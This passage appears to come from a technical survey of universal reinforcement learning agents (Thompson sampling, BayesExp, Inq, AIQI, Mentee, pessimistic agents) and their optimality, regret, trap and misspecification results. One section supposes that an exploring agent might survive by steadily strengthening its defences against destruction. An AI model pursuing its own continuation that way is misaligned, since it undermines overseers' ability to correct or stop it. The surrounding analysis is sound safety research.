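Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal, because the agent acts on one sampled environment for a whole period. Leike and colleagues give an example in which action β gives a reward of 1/2 at every step in the true environment, and action α leads to a detour with no reward. For each k, there is an alternative environment in which taking α twice leads to a better reward, but only after step k. Alternatives with k still in the future always fit the history, so the agent keeps occasionally sampling them and taking α twice. After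 the first α, returning to β would be worth γ/2, but the agent takes α again and gets at most γ²/2. With γ = 0.9, it falls short of the optimal value by at least 0.045 at infinitely many steps. Leike and colleagues expect that sampling a new environment at every step could give strong optimality, under strong assumptions about discounting.

Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling is optimal in mean, but they explicitly leave open whether it is weakly optimal. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* and Cohen and colleagues both cite their paper and describe Thompson sampling as weakly optimal.

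Thompson sampling can also explore more than the Bayes-optimal agent. In another of Leike and colleagues' examples, there are n possible bandits with n + 1 arms each. The first arm always gives a reward of 1 − ε, one unknown arm gives 1, and the rest give 0. For small ε, the Bayes-optimal agent pulls the first arm forever, while Thompson sampling tries about n/2 arms on average until it finds the best one. With n = 100 and ε = 0.01, the Bayes-optimal agent gets 1 unit less reward over 100 steps than it would from the best arm, and Thompson sampling gets about 50 less.

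One can soften this because AIXI's class contains the mixture ξ itself, whose weight never changes. If that weight is 0.99, Thompson sampling draws ξ 99% of the time and then behaves like AIXI. It tests other candidates in the remaining 1% of periods. Leike and colleagues note that this approach can bring Thompson sampling's value in the mixture as close to AIXI's as one likes.

### Information as a goal

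Another approach measures how much the agent would learn from an action. The information gain of a percept is the relative entropy of the posterior after the percept from the posterior before it. Its expected value is the expected fall in the posterior's entropy. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. It is 0 if one candidate has all the weight, and 1 if two candidates have half each.

With ν₃ ruled out, the posterior weights in the example are 0.375 and 0.625, and the entropy is

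−0.375 · log₂ 0.375 − 0.625 · log₂ 0.625 ≈ 0.95 bits.

Taking R once removes all of this uncertainty, because R gives a reward of 1 in ν₁ and 0 in ν₂. Its expected information gain is therefore 0.95 bits. The expected information gain of L is 0 because ν₁ and ν₂ agree about L, so R's stays at 0.95 bits however often the agent takes L.

Laurent Orseau and colleagues defined a knowledge-seeking agent that ignores external reward and maximizes expected information gain. The agent still has to plan, because the order of its actions affects how much it can learn. At the start of the example, the entropy over the three candidates is 1.49 bits. Taking R immediately has an expected gain of only 0.88 bits, because if the reward is 0, ν₂ and ν₃ behave identically from then on. If the agent instead takes L until it knows whether ν₃ is true before taking R, it can expect to gain almost all of the 1.49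 bits.

An earlier agent designed by Orseau looked for surprising percepts instead. Its utility was −log ξ, which is large when the mixture ξ gives the percept a low probability. The expected utility is the entropy of the percept, so the agent is entropy-seeking. A percept can be hard to predict because the agent doesn't know which candidate is true or because the candidates themselves are noisy. Learning removes only the first kind of uncertainty, but an entropy-seeking agent values both.

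In the example, once ν₃ is ruled out, the result of L is a 60–40 coin toss with an entropy of 0.97 bits, while the result of R has an entropy of 0.95 bits. The entropy-seeking agent therefore prefers L, and it would prefer a channel of pure static even more strongly. It can learn nothing more from L, but its preference is the same at every later step, so it never takes R, the only action that would let it learn which environment is true.

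If every candidate is deterministic, this problem disappears, because all uncertainty about percepts then comes from uncertainty about the candidates. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that both kinds of agent are strongly asymptotically optimal over all deterministic computable environments. This is consistent with Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, because optimality here refers to the agents' own goals (entropy and information), not to an external reward.

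### BayesExp: exploring while there is enough to learn

A pure knowledge-seeker is of little use for collecting reward. BayesExp, from Lattimore's 2013 thesis, alternates between seeking information and seeking reward. Its inputs are a class, a prior and a sequence of thresholds εₜ that falls to 0.

1. Calculate the largest information gain that any policy can expect.
2. If it exceeds εₜ, follow the information-seeking policy for one effective horizon.
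3. Otherwise, take the action AIXI would take.

In the example, BayesExp must take R, because avoiding it leaves 0.95 bits of information to gain and the threshold eventually falls below that. If R gives a reward of 1, only ν₁ remains, so the agent has nothing left to learn and keeps taking R for the reward.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* explains that BayesExp does not explore all the time because, if its prior has finite entropy, it has only a finite amount of information to gain. In the example, the total is at most 1.49 bits on average over the agent's own mixture. While the threshold is at least 0.1 bits, each burst of exploration has an expected gain above 0.1 bits, so there are fewer than 15 bursts on average. Between bursts, the agent has approximately accurate beliefs about the effects of every course of action, including those it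 does not take.

BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal if its prior has finite entropy and the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. Without the second condition, a single burst of exploration could take up a fixed share of the agent's life. BayesExp is not strongly asymptotically optimal in general, because during a burst it follows a plan that ignores reward, and the value of that plan can be far below the best available.

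BayesExp and Thompson sampling learn different things. Suppose the example had a third action that gives a reward of 0.1 in ν₁ and 0.2 in ν₂. It is not the best action in either, so Thompson sampling would never take it, but an information-seeking agent might take it to tell the two apart. Leike and colleagues describe Thompson sampling as more reward-oriented than BayesExp because it explores only the policies that would be best in some candidate. BayesExp explores the whole class and learns to predict the results of policies it does not follow.

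### Optimism

An optimistic agent ignores how likely a candidate is, as long as the evidence has not excluded it. Peter Sunehag and Hutter studied such agents for general environments. In the simplest version, the agent has a finite list of candidates. It picks the candidate and policy with the highest predicted value, and follows that policy until the evidence contradicts the candidate. It then removes that candidate and chooses again. Each choice leads either to the predicted reward or to a shorter list.

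In the three-environment example, the agent can get 1 in ν₁, 0.6 in ν₂ and 0.4 in ν₃. The optimistic agent takes R at the first step, and would do so even if ν₁ had a weight of one in a million. At that weight, Thompson sampling would need about a million draws on average to select ν₁.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat* describes optimism as simpler than the information-based methods, but weakly optimal only in a restricted set of environments. The simple version cannot work for AIXI's class because, after any history, some program fits everything so far and predicts a reward of 1 at every later step, whatever the agent does. When the next percept refutes that program, another like it takes its place. The highest predicted reward is therefore always 1 for every action, so the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another.

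### Inq: strong optimality through interruptible expeditions

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues settled an open question by showing that a stochastic policy can be strongly optimal over all computable environments, including those that involve chance. They showed this with an agent they named Inq, for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner.

Inq considers expeditions of every length m. An m-step expedition is the plan with the largest expected information gain over m steps. At each step, Inq may take the first action of a new expedition or the next action of one that started k steps earlier. The probability of each of these options is

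the smaller of 1/(m²(m + 1)) and η · (expected information gain of the expedition when it started),

where η is a constant. With the remaining probability, Inq takes the action AIXI would take. For each m there are m possible values of k, so the options of length m have a total probability of at most 1/(m(m + 1)). These limits add up to 1 over all m.

In the example, with ν₃ ruled out and η = 1, the best one-step expedition is R. Its information gain exceeds the limit of 1/2 for m = 1, so Inq takes R with probability at least 1/2 at every step until it has tried R.

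Inq never commits to finishing an expedition. To complete a three-step one, it has to choose that expedition three times in a row, each time with a probability of at most 1/36, so its chance of completing it is at most 1 in 46,656. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may seem inefficient, but if Inq always completed its long expeditions, its value would keep dropping sharply forever, as it does for Thompson sampling and BayesExp.

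The proof starts from the finite-entropy prior, which limits the total information Inq can gain, so with probability 1 its exploration probability tends to 0. This can happen only if even the most informative expedition of each length would eventually yield little new information. The mixture's predictions are then accurate for every plan of that length, not only for the one Inq follows. If the effective horizon is bounded, one fixed length m covers almost all the reward the agent cares about. Inq therefore plans with accurate predictions and rarely departs from the plan, so its gap tends to 0.

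The theorem assumes that the true environment is in the class. It also needs a small change to AIXI's usual weights, which Cohen and colleagues make proportional to 2^(−(1+ε)K(ν)) to guarantee finite entropy. With ε = 0.1, a 1,000-bit program gets about 2⁻¹¹⁰⁰ instead of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The bounded horizon is a more serious restriction. For every fixed number of steps k, the errors in predictions k steps ahead tend to 0, but if an agent's horizon keeps growing, its predictions may never become accurate over the whole horizon. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal over all computable environments.

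### AIQI: learning values without a model of the environment

Kim and Lee's 2026 paper presents AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), an agent that predicts its own future return for each action it could take now and picks the action with the highest prediction. It has no candidate environments, which makes it model-free in reinforcement learning terms. Kim and Lee say it is the first model-free agent with a proof of asymptotic near-optimality in general environments.

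AIQI's parameters are a horizon H, the number M of levels to which it rounds returns, a period N of at least H steps, and an exploration rate τ.

1. Insert past returns into the record of actions and percepts. The return from a given step depends on the next H rewards, so recent returns are not yet available. AIQI therefore inserts a return only at every N-th step, and uses N separate predictors, one for each position in the cycle.
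2. For each possible action, use a Bayesian mixture over return-predictors to calculate the expected return.
3. With probability 1 − τ, take the action with the highest expected return. Otherwise, pick an action at random.

If AIQI prefers L in the three-environment example and its exploration rate τ is 0.001, it takes R by chance once in 2,000 steps on average. Because AIQI takes random actions at a constant rate, every sequence of actions has a positive probability, which lets it learn about actions it does not prefer. But it never stops acting randomly, so its gap need not tend to 0. The theorem is that, for any chosen tolerance ε and with suitable settings, the gap eventually stays below ε plus any positive margin, however small, with probability 1. For a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.1, Kim and Lee's conditions allow an exploration rate of at most 0.001, and require at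 least 1,000 levels, a horizon of 66 steps and a period of at least 104.

The theorem also requires its own version of a grain of truth. AIXI's class must contain the true environment, whereas each of AIQI's mixtures must contain the true distribution of AIQI's own returns in that environment. These returns depend on AIQI's actions, which depend on its predictions, which depend on the mixture, so it is not obvious that any class of predictors can contain an account of the agent that uses it. Kim and Lee rely on a known construction, the reflective oracle, which is discussed later with environments that contain the agent.

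AIQI can also go wrong when it learns from another player's behaviour. Suppose that pressing button 1 several times in a row gives a reward of 1, starting with button 1 and then making a mistake gives 0, and starting with any other button always gives a small reward. If AIQI learns from the record of a clumsy player who usually fails to complete the sequence, it correctly learns that starting with button 1 led to low returns for that player, so it avoids button 1. An agent with a model of the environment could work out that it would do better than the player. Hutter's theorem on self-optimizing policies guarantees this kind of learning for AIXI when some policy can achieve it, and Kim and Lee prove that AIQI lacks this property.

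### Tests in small worlds

The guarantees are about an infinite future and do not show how the agents behave early on. In 2017, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter compared approximations of several of these agents in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. Their standard test was a maze on a 10 × 10 grid. One tile held a dispenser, which gave a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 whenever the agent was on it. Walking over an empty tile gave a reward of −1, and bumping into a wall gave −10. The agent saw only which of the four neighbouring tiles were walls, so it could recognize the dispenser only by its rewards. The best policy was to find the dispenser and stay on it, for an average reward of 75 per step.

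The agents could not consider all programs, or even all mazes, since a 6 × 6 grid with two kinds of tile has about 70 billion layouts. In one set of tests, the agents knew the maze and had one candidate for each possible position of the dispenser. In another, they had separate beliefs about every tile. They planned by simulating 600 possible futures, each six steps long, with a discount factor of 0.99. Each result was an average over 50 runs.

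The approximation of AIXI effectively stopped exploring after about 150 steps with either kind of model. In a larger maze with several dispensers, it settled for a poor one and never found the best, as expected from the theory. It explored more with separate beliefs about each tile, because finding one dispenser then did not rule out others. The paper describes its performance with this model as significantly better, but in *AIXIjs*, Aslanides's thesis on the same software, the agent earned less reward with it.

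Thompson sampling usually did worse than the approximation of AIXI, despite its better guarantee. In the thesis, none of the 50 Thompson sampling runs found the dispenser within the first 50 steps. Aslanides and colleagues explain that each sampled candidate had the dispenser on one particular tile, so the agent went there and waited, which is a slow way to search a maze. They add that if the tile was more than six steps away, the planner did not look far enough ahead to predict the reward. The difference shrank when both agents planned ten steps ahead with a limit of 100 milliseconds per action, because planning with one candidate takes less computation than planning with the whole mixture. Thompson sampling outperformed the standard model-free method Q-learning with random exploration.

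The knowledge-seeking agents behaved as the calculation with L and R suggests. When the maze contained a tile that produced random percepts, the entropy-seeking agents stayed on it and explored no further. With one candidate per dispenser position, they also stayed at the dispenser, since only its random payouts were still unpredictable. The information-seeking agent ignored the noise. In one illustrated run with separate beliefs about each tile, it walked past the dispenser and had discovered more than 90% of the maze by step 440.

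These results provide little evidence for or against the asymptotic theorems. With a discount factor of 0.99, the effective horizon at a tolerance of 1% is 459 steps, but the planner looked only six steps ahead. Thompson sampling therefore switched to a new candidate far sooner than the theory prescribes, and could not follow the optimal policy for the candidate it had drawn.

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues added Inq and BayesExp to the comparison, using the same software, planner settings and number of runs. On 10 × 10 grids, Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling performed about equally well. On 20 × 20 grids, Inq performed similarly to BayesExp and better than Thompson sampling. When Thompson sampling drew a dispenser position beyond its planning horizon, it moved at random, whereas Inq and BayesExp always had an incentive to visit new tiles. Cohen and colleagues remark that good exploration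 in a gridworld only requires visiting new places, so these tests do not show how well Inq would find subtler experiments.

In 2026, Kim and Lee compared a computable version of AIQI with an approximation of AIXI on a biased game of rock-paper-scissors, a simplified form of poker and a 4 × 4 grid. Both agents used context tree weighting, a fast Bayesian mixture over models in which the next symbol depends on a limited number of recent ones. Over eight runs per game, AIQI collected more reward for the same computing time, mainly because it does not plan and so takes far more steps per second. With orders of magnitude more computation, the approximation of AIXI can reach optimal play in these games. AIQI's settings were also well outside the conditions of its theorem, since it used only 9 or 13 levels for returns and no extra steps between the horizon and the period. The tests are therefore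 evidence that predicting returns takes little computation, but they do not show that AIQI explores enough in harder environments.

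## Traps and the cost of exploring

The exploring agents earn 1 per step in ν₁ because they eventually try R. In ν₂, they lose all future reward when they try it. The two environments assign the same probabilities to percepts until the first R, so no agent can explore R in one and avoid it in the other.

Suppose ν₂ is true and the evidence has nearly ruled out ν₃. Thompson sampling acts on one environment at a time, drawn from the posterior. It takes L for an average of 73 more steps, as it would if ν₁ were true, then draws ν₁, takes R and earns 0 forever. The Bayes-optimal agent has the same beliefs but keeps taking L and earning 0.6.

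| True environment | Agent | Long-run reward per step | Best value still available | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ν₁ | Thompson sampling | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ν₁ | Bayes-optimal | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 |
| ν₂ | Thompson sampling | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ν₂ | Bayes-optimal | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

Asymptotic optimality depends only on the last column, so Thompson sampling meets it in both environments and the Bayes-optimal agent fails to meet it in ν₁. Yet if ν₁ and ν₂ have probabilities of 0.375 and 0.625, Thompson sampling has an expected long-run reward of 0.375 per step, compared with 0.6 for the Bayes-optimal agent.

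Thompson sampling meets the criterion in ν₂ because V\*(μ | h) depends on the history h. After the first R, no policy can earn anything, so every policy is optimal. Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter remark in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent acts optimally once it is in a trap. The criterion measures whether an agent eventually does as well as it can from its current situation, regardless of how it got there.

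### Regret from the first step

Regret compares the agent with a policy that knew the environment from the start. Over m steps, it is

R(m) = (highest expected total reward of any policy in μ) − (expected total reward of π),

without discounting. Regret is sublinear if R(m)/m tends to 0, which means that the average loss per step vanishes. Counting from the point where ν₃ is nearly ruled out, Thompson sampling's regret in ν₂ is about 0.6 × (m − 73), or 5,956 after 10,000 steps. The Bayes-optimal agent has no regret in ν₂, but 4,000 in ν₁.

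No policy has sublinear regret in both ν₁ and ν₂. Let p be the probability that a policy ever takes R after seeing only the results of L. Those results are the same in both environments, so p is too. In the long run, the regret per step is at least 0.4 × (1 − p) in ν₁ and 0.6 × p in ν₂. The best compromise is p = 0.4, which gives 0.24 in each.

Leike presents a starker example, due to Hutter, with two possible environments. In one, the first of two actions leads to reward 1 forever and the second to reward 0 forever. In the other, the rewards are swapped. An agent that chooses by tossing a coin has an expected regret of m/2 after m steps in both environments, and no policy can guarantee less.

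The problem arises even with finitely many candidates, so it does not come from the size of AIXI's class. The essay *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls a class learnable if some family of policies brings the regret (here with discounting) towards 0 in every member as the agent becomes more patient. If every finite subset of a countable class is learnable, so is the whole class. An unlearnable countable class must therefore contain an unlearnable finite subset, such as ν₁ and ν₂. The essay says that how an agent should act when there may be traps is a big open question.

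### When mistakes can be repaired

Leike's recoverability condition excludes traps. Let one agent follow the best policy for μ from the start, and let another follow some policy π, however bad, for t − 1 steps. Compare the best values available to them from step t onwards. μ is recoverable if

the largest difference, over all π, between the expected values of V\*(μ | h) for the two agents

tends to 0 as t grows. ν₁ is recoverable, because a value of 1 is available after every history. ν₂ is not, because the best value stays at 0.6 for an agent that has taken only L and is 0 for one that has taken R. An agent that has taken only L therefore doesn't know whether its own world is recoverable.

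Leike proves that if an environment μ is recoverable and a policy π is asymptotically optimal in mean in μ, then π has sublinear regret. Recoverability means that the agent's early mistakes hardly reduce the value still available to it, and asymptotic optimality means that the agent collects nearly all of that value. So from late steps onwards, no other policy can expect noticeably more discounted reward, and a further lemma uses this to bound the undiscounted regret. Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, so it has sublinear regret in every recoverable environment in its class.

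The lemma requires every step to have positive discount weight, the weights never to increase, and the effective horizon to grow more slowly than the agent's age. A constant discount factor meets all three conditions but makes recoverability hard to achieve. Suppose a mistake can leave the agent ten unrewarded steps from the place where it earns 1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best value after the mistake is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, however old the agent is, so this world is not recoverable.

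Leike instead weights step t in proportion to e^(−√t)/√t. The 1% horizon is then about 940 steps at age 10,000 and 9,200 steps at age one million, when the ten lost steps carry only 0.5% of the remaining weight. When the horizon grows without limit, recoverability holds in any finite world where the agent can always find its way back.

The converse of the theorem is false. If one slot machine always pays 1 and another always pays 0, an agent that plays the bad one at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on makes only 20 mistakes in its first million steps, and its regret is sublinear. With a constant discount factor γ, however, its value is at least 1 − γ below the optimal value at each of those steps, so the gap does not converge to 0.

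### Why thorough exploration is dangerous

Cohen, Catt and Hutter show that the danger in ν₂ is general. Their theorem concerns an agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal over all computable environments, and any event E, such as the agent's destruction. E is accessible infinitely often if there are

- a kind of situation that an algorithm can recognize and that recurs infinitely often,
- a computable plan of some fixed length k, and
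- a fixed probability ε above 0,

such that following the plan from any such situation causes E with a probability above ε. The theorem also needs the No Heaven assumption, that in the true environment the value of the agent's policy does not approach 1, the maximum. Then, with probability 1, E either happens or stops being accessible infinitely often. If E is the agent's destruction, the paper calls the second outcome incapacitation.

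The proof first shows that the agent must try everything.

1. Suppose a situation recurs for ever, but the agent carries out some plan from it only n − 1 times.
2. Consider an environment ν that behaves like μ until the plan has been carried out n times and then gives the maximum reward for ever. ν is computable, and the agent's percepts are the same in ν as in μ.
3. If the plan is one step long, the agent is infinitely often one action away from a value of 1 in ν. By the No Heaven assumption, its own value stays below 1 by some margin, so it is not strongly optimal in ν. This contradicts the premise.
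4. For longer plans, the argument proceeds by induction. An agent that completes the first k − 1 steps infinitely often is infinitely often one action away from the maximum reward.
5. The agent therefore carries out every computable plan infinitely often from every recognizable situation that keeps recurring. If one of these plans destroys it with a probability of at least ε each time, its chance of surviving n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which tends to 0.

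With ε = 0.001, the chance of surviving 10,000 attempts is below 0.005%. The theorem is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents, because it requires the dangerous situation to take up a non-vanishing fraction of the agent's time. Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all try everything in this way even without the No Heaven assumption.

One author recalls wondering as a child whether jumping from high enough would let them fly. It seemed unlikely, but never finding out might have meant missing a huge opportunity. An asymptotically optimal agent has to jump to find out whether it is missing one.

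However, "incapacitated" covers more than the word suggests. Suppose an agent keeps strengthening its defences, so that the chance of any plan destroying it tends to 0. That chance eventually falls below any fixed ε > 0, so the agent counts as incapacitated even though it may have lost nothing it values. The theorem therefore leaves open the possibility that an explorer survives by making its world safe before one of its experiments kills it. The theorem does not apply to AIXI, because AIXI is not asymptotically optimal. The paper describes AIXI's decision to stop exploring as reasonable given this result.

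### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose an agent called Mentee, which hands exploration to a mentor. It has one posterior over environments and another over the mentor's possible policies. At each step, it may let the mentor choose the action, with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn from doing so, much as Inq does with its expeditions. Otherwise it takes the action AIXI would take.

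The theorems assume that the true environment and the mentor's policy are both in Mentee's classes, that both priors have finite entropy, and that the effective horizon is bounded. Under these assumptions, with probability 1, Mentee's chance of deferring to the mentor tends to 0, and in the long run its value is at least that of the mentor's policy. But nothing guarantees that Mentee will find a policy better than the mentor's. If ν₁ is the true environment and the mentor always takes L, Mentee never finds out about R.

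Mentee's own actions can still be fatal. Suppose the prior weights are swapped, so that ν₁ has 0.5 and ν₂ has 0.3, and ν₂ is true. Even with a mentor who always takes L, the weight of ν₁ rises towards 0.625. R then looks better than L, so Mentee takes R and earns 0 for ever. This does not violate the guarantee, because the mentor's policy is also worth 0 from then on. The paper acknowledges that only Mentee's exploration is safe, and that Mentee could destroy itself through poor generalization.

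The paper also reports a test on a 10 × 10 grid where each cell held a trap with probability 0.2. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than Thompson sampling, BayesExp, Inq and the mentor itself, and deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The other learning agents explored until they fell into traps.

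A guarantee accounts for falls into traps only if regret is measured from the start. Vanessa Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves a regret bound for an agent that can delegate actions to an advisor, when the candidate environments are finitely many Markov decision processes with finitely many states. The advisor must avoid unsafe actions and have some chance of taking the best action, but it need not be optimal.

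In a finite world, an agent can eventually ask about every state. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) allows infinitely many states and assumes that advice carries over between similar ones. Copying the mentor's action from a state a distance d away, rather than taking the mentor's action for the current state, changes the probabilities of what happens next by at most L × d, for some constant L. The agent predicts what the mentor would do, then checks whether the mentor, when asked, took that action in a state within a distance ε. If not, the agent asks for help.

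When a single number describes each state and the agent lives for T steps, the method sets ε to 1/√T. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, the agent then mispredicts the mentor about T^(1/4) times. Each error adds at most L/√T to the risk of irreversible harm, so the total risk is about L/T^(1/4), which tends to 0 as T grows. For T = 1,000,000, the agent makes about 32 errors, with a total risk of about 0.03 × L. Even if each unit of risk means losing the whole lifetime's reward, the regret is only of order T^(3/4).

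Here regret means the shortfall from what the mentor would have earned starting from the same initial state, so it includes the full loss from falling into a trap. The number of questions the agent asks also grows as T^(3/4) when one number describes the state, or about 32,000 questions in a million steps. When ten numbers describe the state, the exponent is 21/22 and the agent asks about 530,000. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It needs an exact measure of similarity, and recognizing unfamiliar situations is a major open problem. It also ignores rewards and learns only from the mentor's answers, so the theorem does not guarantee that the agent will do better than the mentor.

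### Planning for the worst plausible model

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) also restricts what the agent does when it acts alone. The agent ranks the candidate environments by posterior weight and selects them from the top down until their total weight exceeds a chosen level β. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case value across the selected environments.

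With the same swapped weights, ν₁ has a weight near 0.625 and ν₂ has one near 0.375. If β is 0.5, the set contains only ν₁ and the agent takes R. If β is 0.7, the set contains both, so R has a worst-case value of 0 and L has 0.6. The agent then takes L, which is the right choice if ν₂ is true.

A pessimist working alone would also avoid R in ν₁, so this agent has a mentor too. At each step, it draws an environment and a model of the mentor from its posteriors. It defers if that mentor's value in that environment exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if the agent's worst-case value is 0. A mentor who takes R in ν₁ can therefore show the agent that R is safe. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's value eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the chance of deferring tends to 0. They assume that every actual reward exceeds some positive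 minimum, so the losses in the example would have to give a reward slightly above 0 for the theorem to apply.

They also prove a safety theorem that covers the agent's whole life. Let E be an event that has not happened yet, and let μ′ be an environment that behaves like μ until E happens and then gives reward 0 forever. Environments like μ′, which stop an agent from exploring under the dogmatic prior, protect the agent here. Until E happens, evidence cannot change the ratio between the weights of μ′ and μ.

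If the weight of μ′ exceeds 1 − β, then μ′ must be among the candidates the agent considers. Any action that causes E then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent does something else or defers. Since the weight of μ rarely falls far below its prior value, neither does that of μ′. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is therefore at least

1 − (1 − β)/w(μ′).

If w(μ′) is 0.01, a β of 0.9999 keeps the risk at or below 1%. Nobody has to specify E in advance, but the agent's class must contain every environment that a program can simulate within certain time and memory limits, and checking for E must fit within those limits. The theorem does not cover catastrophes that the mentor causes first.

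The agent gives up taking unprecedented actions on its own, harmful or not, but it can still improve on the mentor in familiar situations. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives 1/2, and the mentor picks between them by tossing a fair coin. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β.

### Whether caution only moves the burden to the prior

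Pessimism arguably just replaces one dependence on the prior with another, because w(μ′) appears in the bound. If the shortest program for μ′ has 1,000 bits, a 1% risk would require 1 − β to be about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁷. Cohen and Hutter answer that the mentor can act alone at first, so that μ gains weight before the agent takes over.

That answer deals with only part of the problem, because the mentor's safe actions never change the ratio between μ′ and μ. If describing E takes 20 more bits, μ′ has about a millionth of the weight of μ. Even if μ has nearly all the weight, 1 − β must be about 10⁻⁸ to limit the risk to 1%. At that setting, the agent also leaves the first occurrence of every harmless event to the mentor if the event takes up to about 26 bits to describe.

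Still, the pessimist can avoid danger with a less accurate prior than AIXI needs, as long as that prior gives the danger more than a tiny weight. With ν₃ ruled out, AIXI avoids R only if ν₂ has a weight of at least 0.4. With β = 0.99, the pessimist avoids R whenever ν₂ has a weight above 0.01. If a poor prior gives ν₂ a weight of 0.06 when 0.6 would have been reasonable, AIXI takes R and the pessimist does not.

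The drawback of pessimism is greater sensitivity to imaginary dangers. If ν₁ is true and the prior gives ν₂ a weight of 0.02, AIXI takes R and earns 1 forever, while the pessimist needs a mentor to take R first. The pessimist therefore relies less on its prior and more on the mentor, who must know which actions are safe and good and be willing to take them.

### Caution without a mentor

Researchers have also begun to study irreversible mistakes by agents that have nobody to ask for help. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies an agent that may abstain from acting when a single action can have infinite expected regret. It proves two impossibility results on the need for caution and its limits, and gives a cautious algorithm with sublinear regret whenever the inputs come from a fixed distribution.

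*When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (2026) considers a controller that can gather information repeatedly before it commits. The controller doesn't know the value of a number θ, but it stays safe if it acts as if θ were lower than it is. In each episode, it subtracts a margin of error from its estimate and acts on the result. If the estimate is 103 and the margin is 5, it acts as if θ were 98, which is safe if the true value is 100. The chance that it ever acts unsafely is at most a chosen δ. Its regret comes mainly from the margins, which shrink as it gathers information.

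This method relies on safe actions that provide evidence about dangerous ones. L provides no such evidence in the three-environment example. If L gave a reward with probability 0.6 in ν₁ but 0.5 in ν₂, about 350 steps of L would typically shift the odds by a factor of 1,000 towards the true environment, and the agent could decide about R without trying it.

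## What the posterior does when the true environment is not in the class

Most of the guarantees so far depend on dominance, the inequality ξ(e) ≥ w(μ) · μ(e). Under misspecification, when the true environment μ is not in the hypothesis class, w(μ) is 0 and the inequality reduces to ξ(e) ≥ 0, which holds for any predictor.

The posterior can still be computed, but Bayes' rule only compares candidates with each other. In *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, Shalizi (2009) likens Bayesian updating to natural selection, where a candidate's weight is its share of the population and its likelihood is its fitness. Updating does not create new candidates when all the existing ones are wrong.

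### The closest candidate wins

Suppose the agent in the three-environment example takes only L, and the true probability that L yields a reward is 0.55. No candidate matches this, since the probability is 0.6 under ν₁ and ν₂ and 0.4 under ν₃.

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, give a short argument for what happens to the weights. After n percepts, the log-odds between two candidates ν and ρ are

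ln(w(ν | h)/w(ρ | h)) = ln(w(ν)/w(ρ)) + Σ ln(ν(eₜ)/ρ(eₜ)), summed over the n steps.

Each term of the sum equals ln(μ(eₜ)/ρ(eₜ)) − ln(μ(eₜ)/ν(eₜ)). If the percepts are independent draws from μ, the law of large numbers applies to both parts. The average of ln(μ(eₜ)/ν(eₜ)) tends to

D(μ, ν) = Σ μ(e) · ln(μ(e)/ν(e)), summed over the possible percepts e,

which is the one-step relative entropy between μ and ν. The log-odds therefore grow like n · (D(μ, ρ) − D(μ, ν)), and the odds in favour of the candidate with the smaller relative entropy grow exponentially.

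In the example, D is 0.55 · ln(0.55/0.6) + 0.45 · ln(0.45/0.4) ≈ 0.005 for the candidates at 0.6, and about 0.046 for ν₃. The log-odds against ν₃ therefore rise by 0.041 per step on average. After 110 wins and 90 losses, ν₃ has a weight of about 0.000075. When ν₁ was true, ν₃ reached the same weight after 60 wins and 40 losses. Misspecification has slowed the elimination of ν₃ but not stopped it.

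The mixture now predicts a win with probability 0.6, and always will. Before the first step it predicted 0.56, which was nearly right, so learning has made its predictions worse. A fixed average with a weight of 0.75 on the candidates at 0.6 and 0.25 on ν₃ would predict exactly 0.55, but Bayes' rule moves the weight towards the best single candidate, not towards the weights that give the best average.

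*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) proves the general theorem that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on the candidates closest to the truth in relative entropy, a set Berk calls the asymptotic carrier. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extends this to infinite-dimensional families and shows how fast the posterior concentrates. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples where positive prior weight near the closest candidate is not enough to guarantee this concentration.

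The bound on prediction errors also has a version for this case. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, prove that for every candidate ρ in the class,

expected total squared error over n steps ≤ ln(1/w(ρ)) + Dₙ(μ, ρ),

where Dₙ is the relative entropy over all n steps. The proof applies dominance to ρ in place of μ. If the class contains μ, we can set ρ = μ, the last term disappears, and Solomonoff's bound returns. In the example, the candidates at 0.6 have a joint weight of 0.8, so the bound is 0.22 + 0.0051n. The actual total grows by about 0.005 per step, to about 50 after 10,000 steps, whereas it had a finite limit when ν₁ was true. If Dₙ grows more slowly than n for some candidate, the average error per step still tends to 0.

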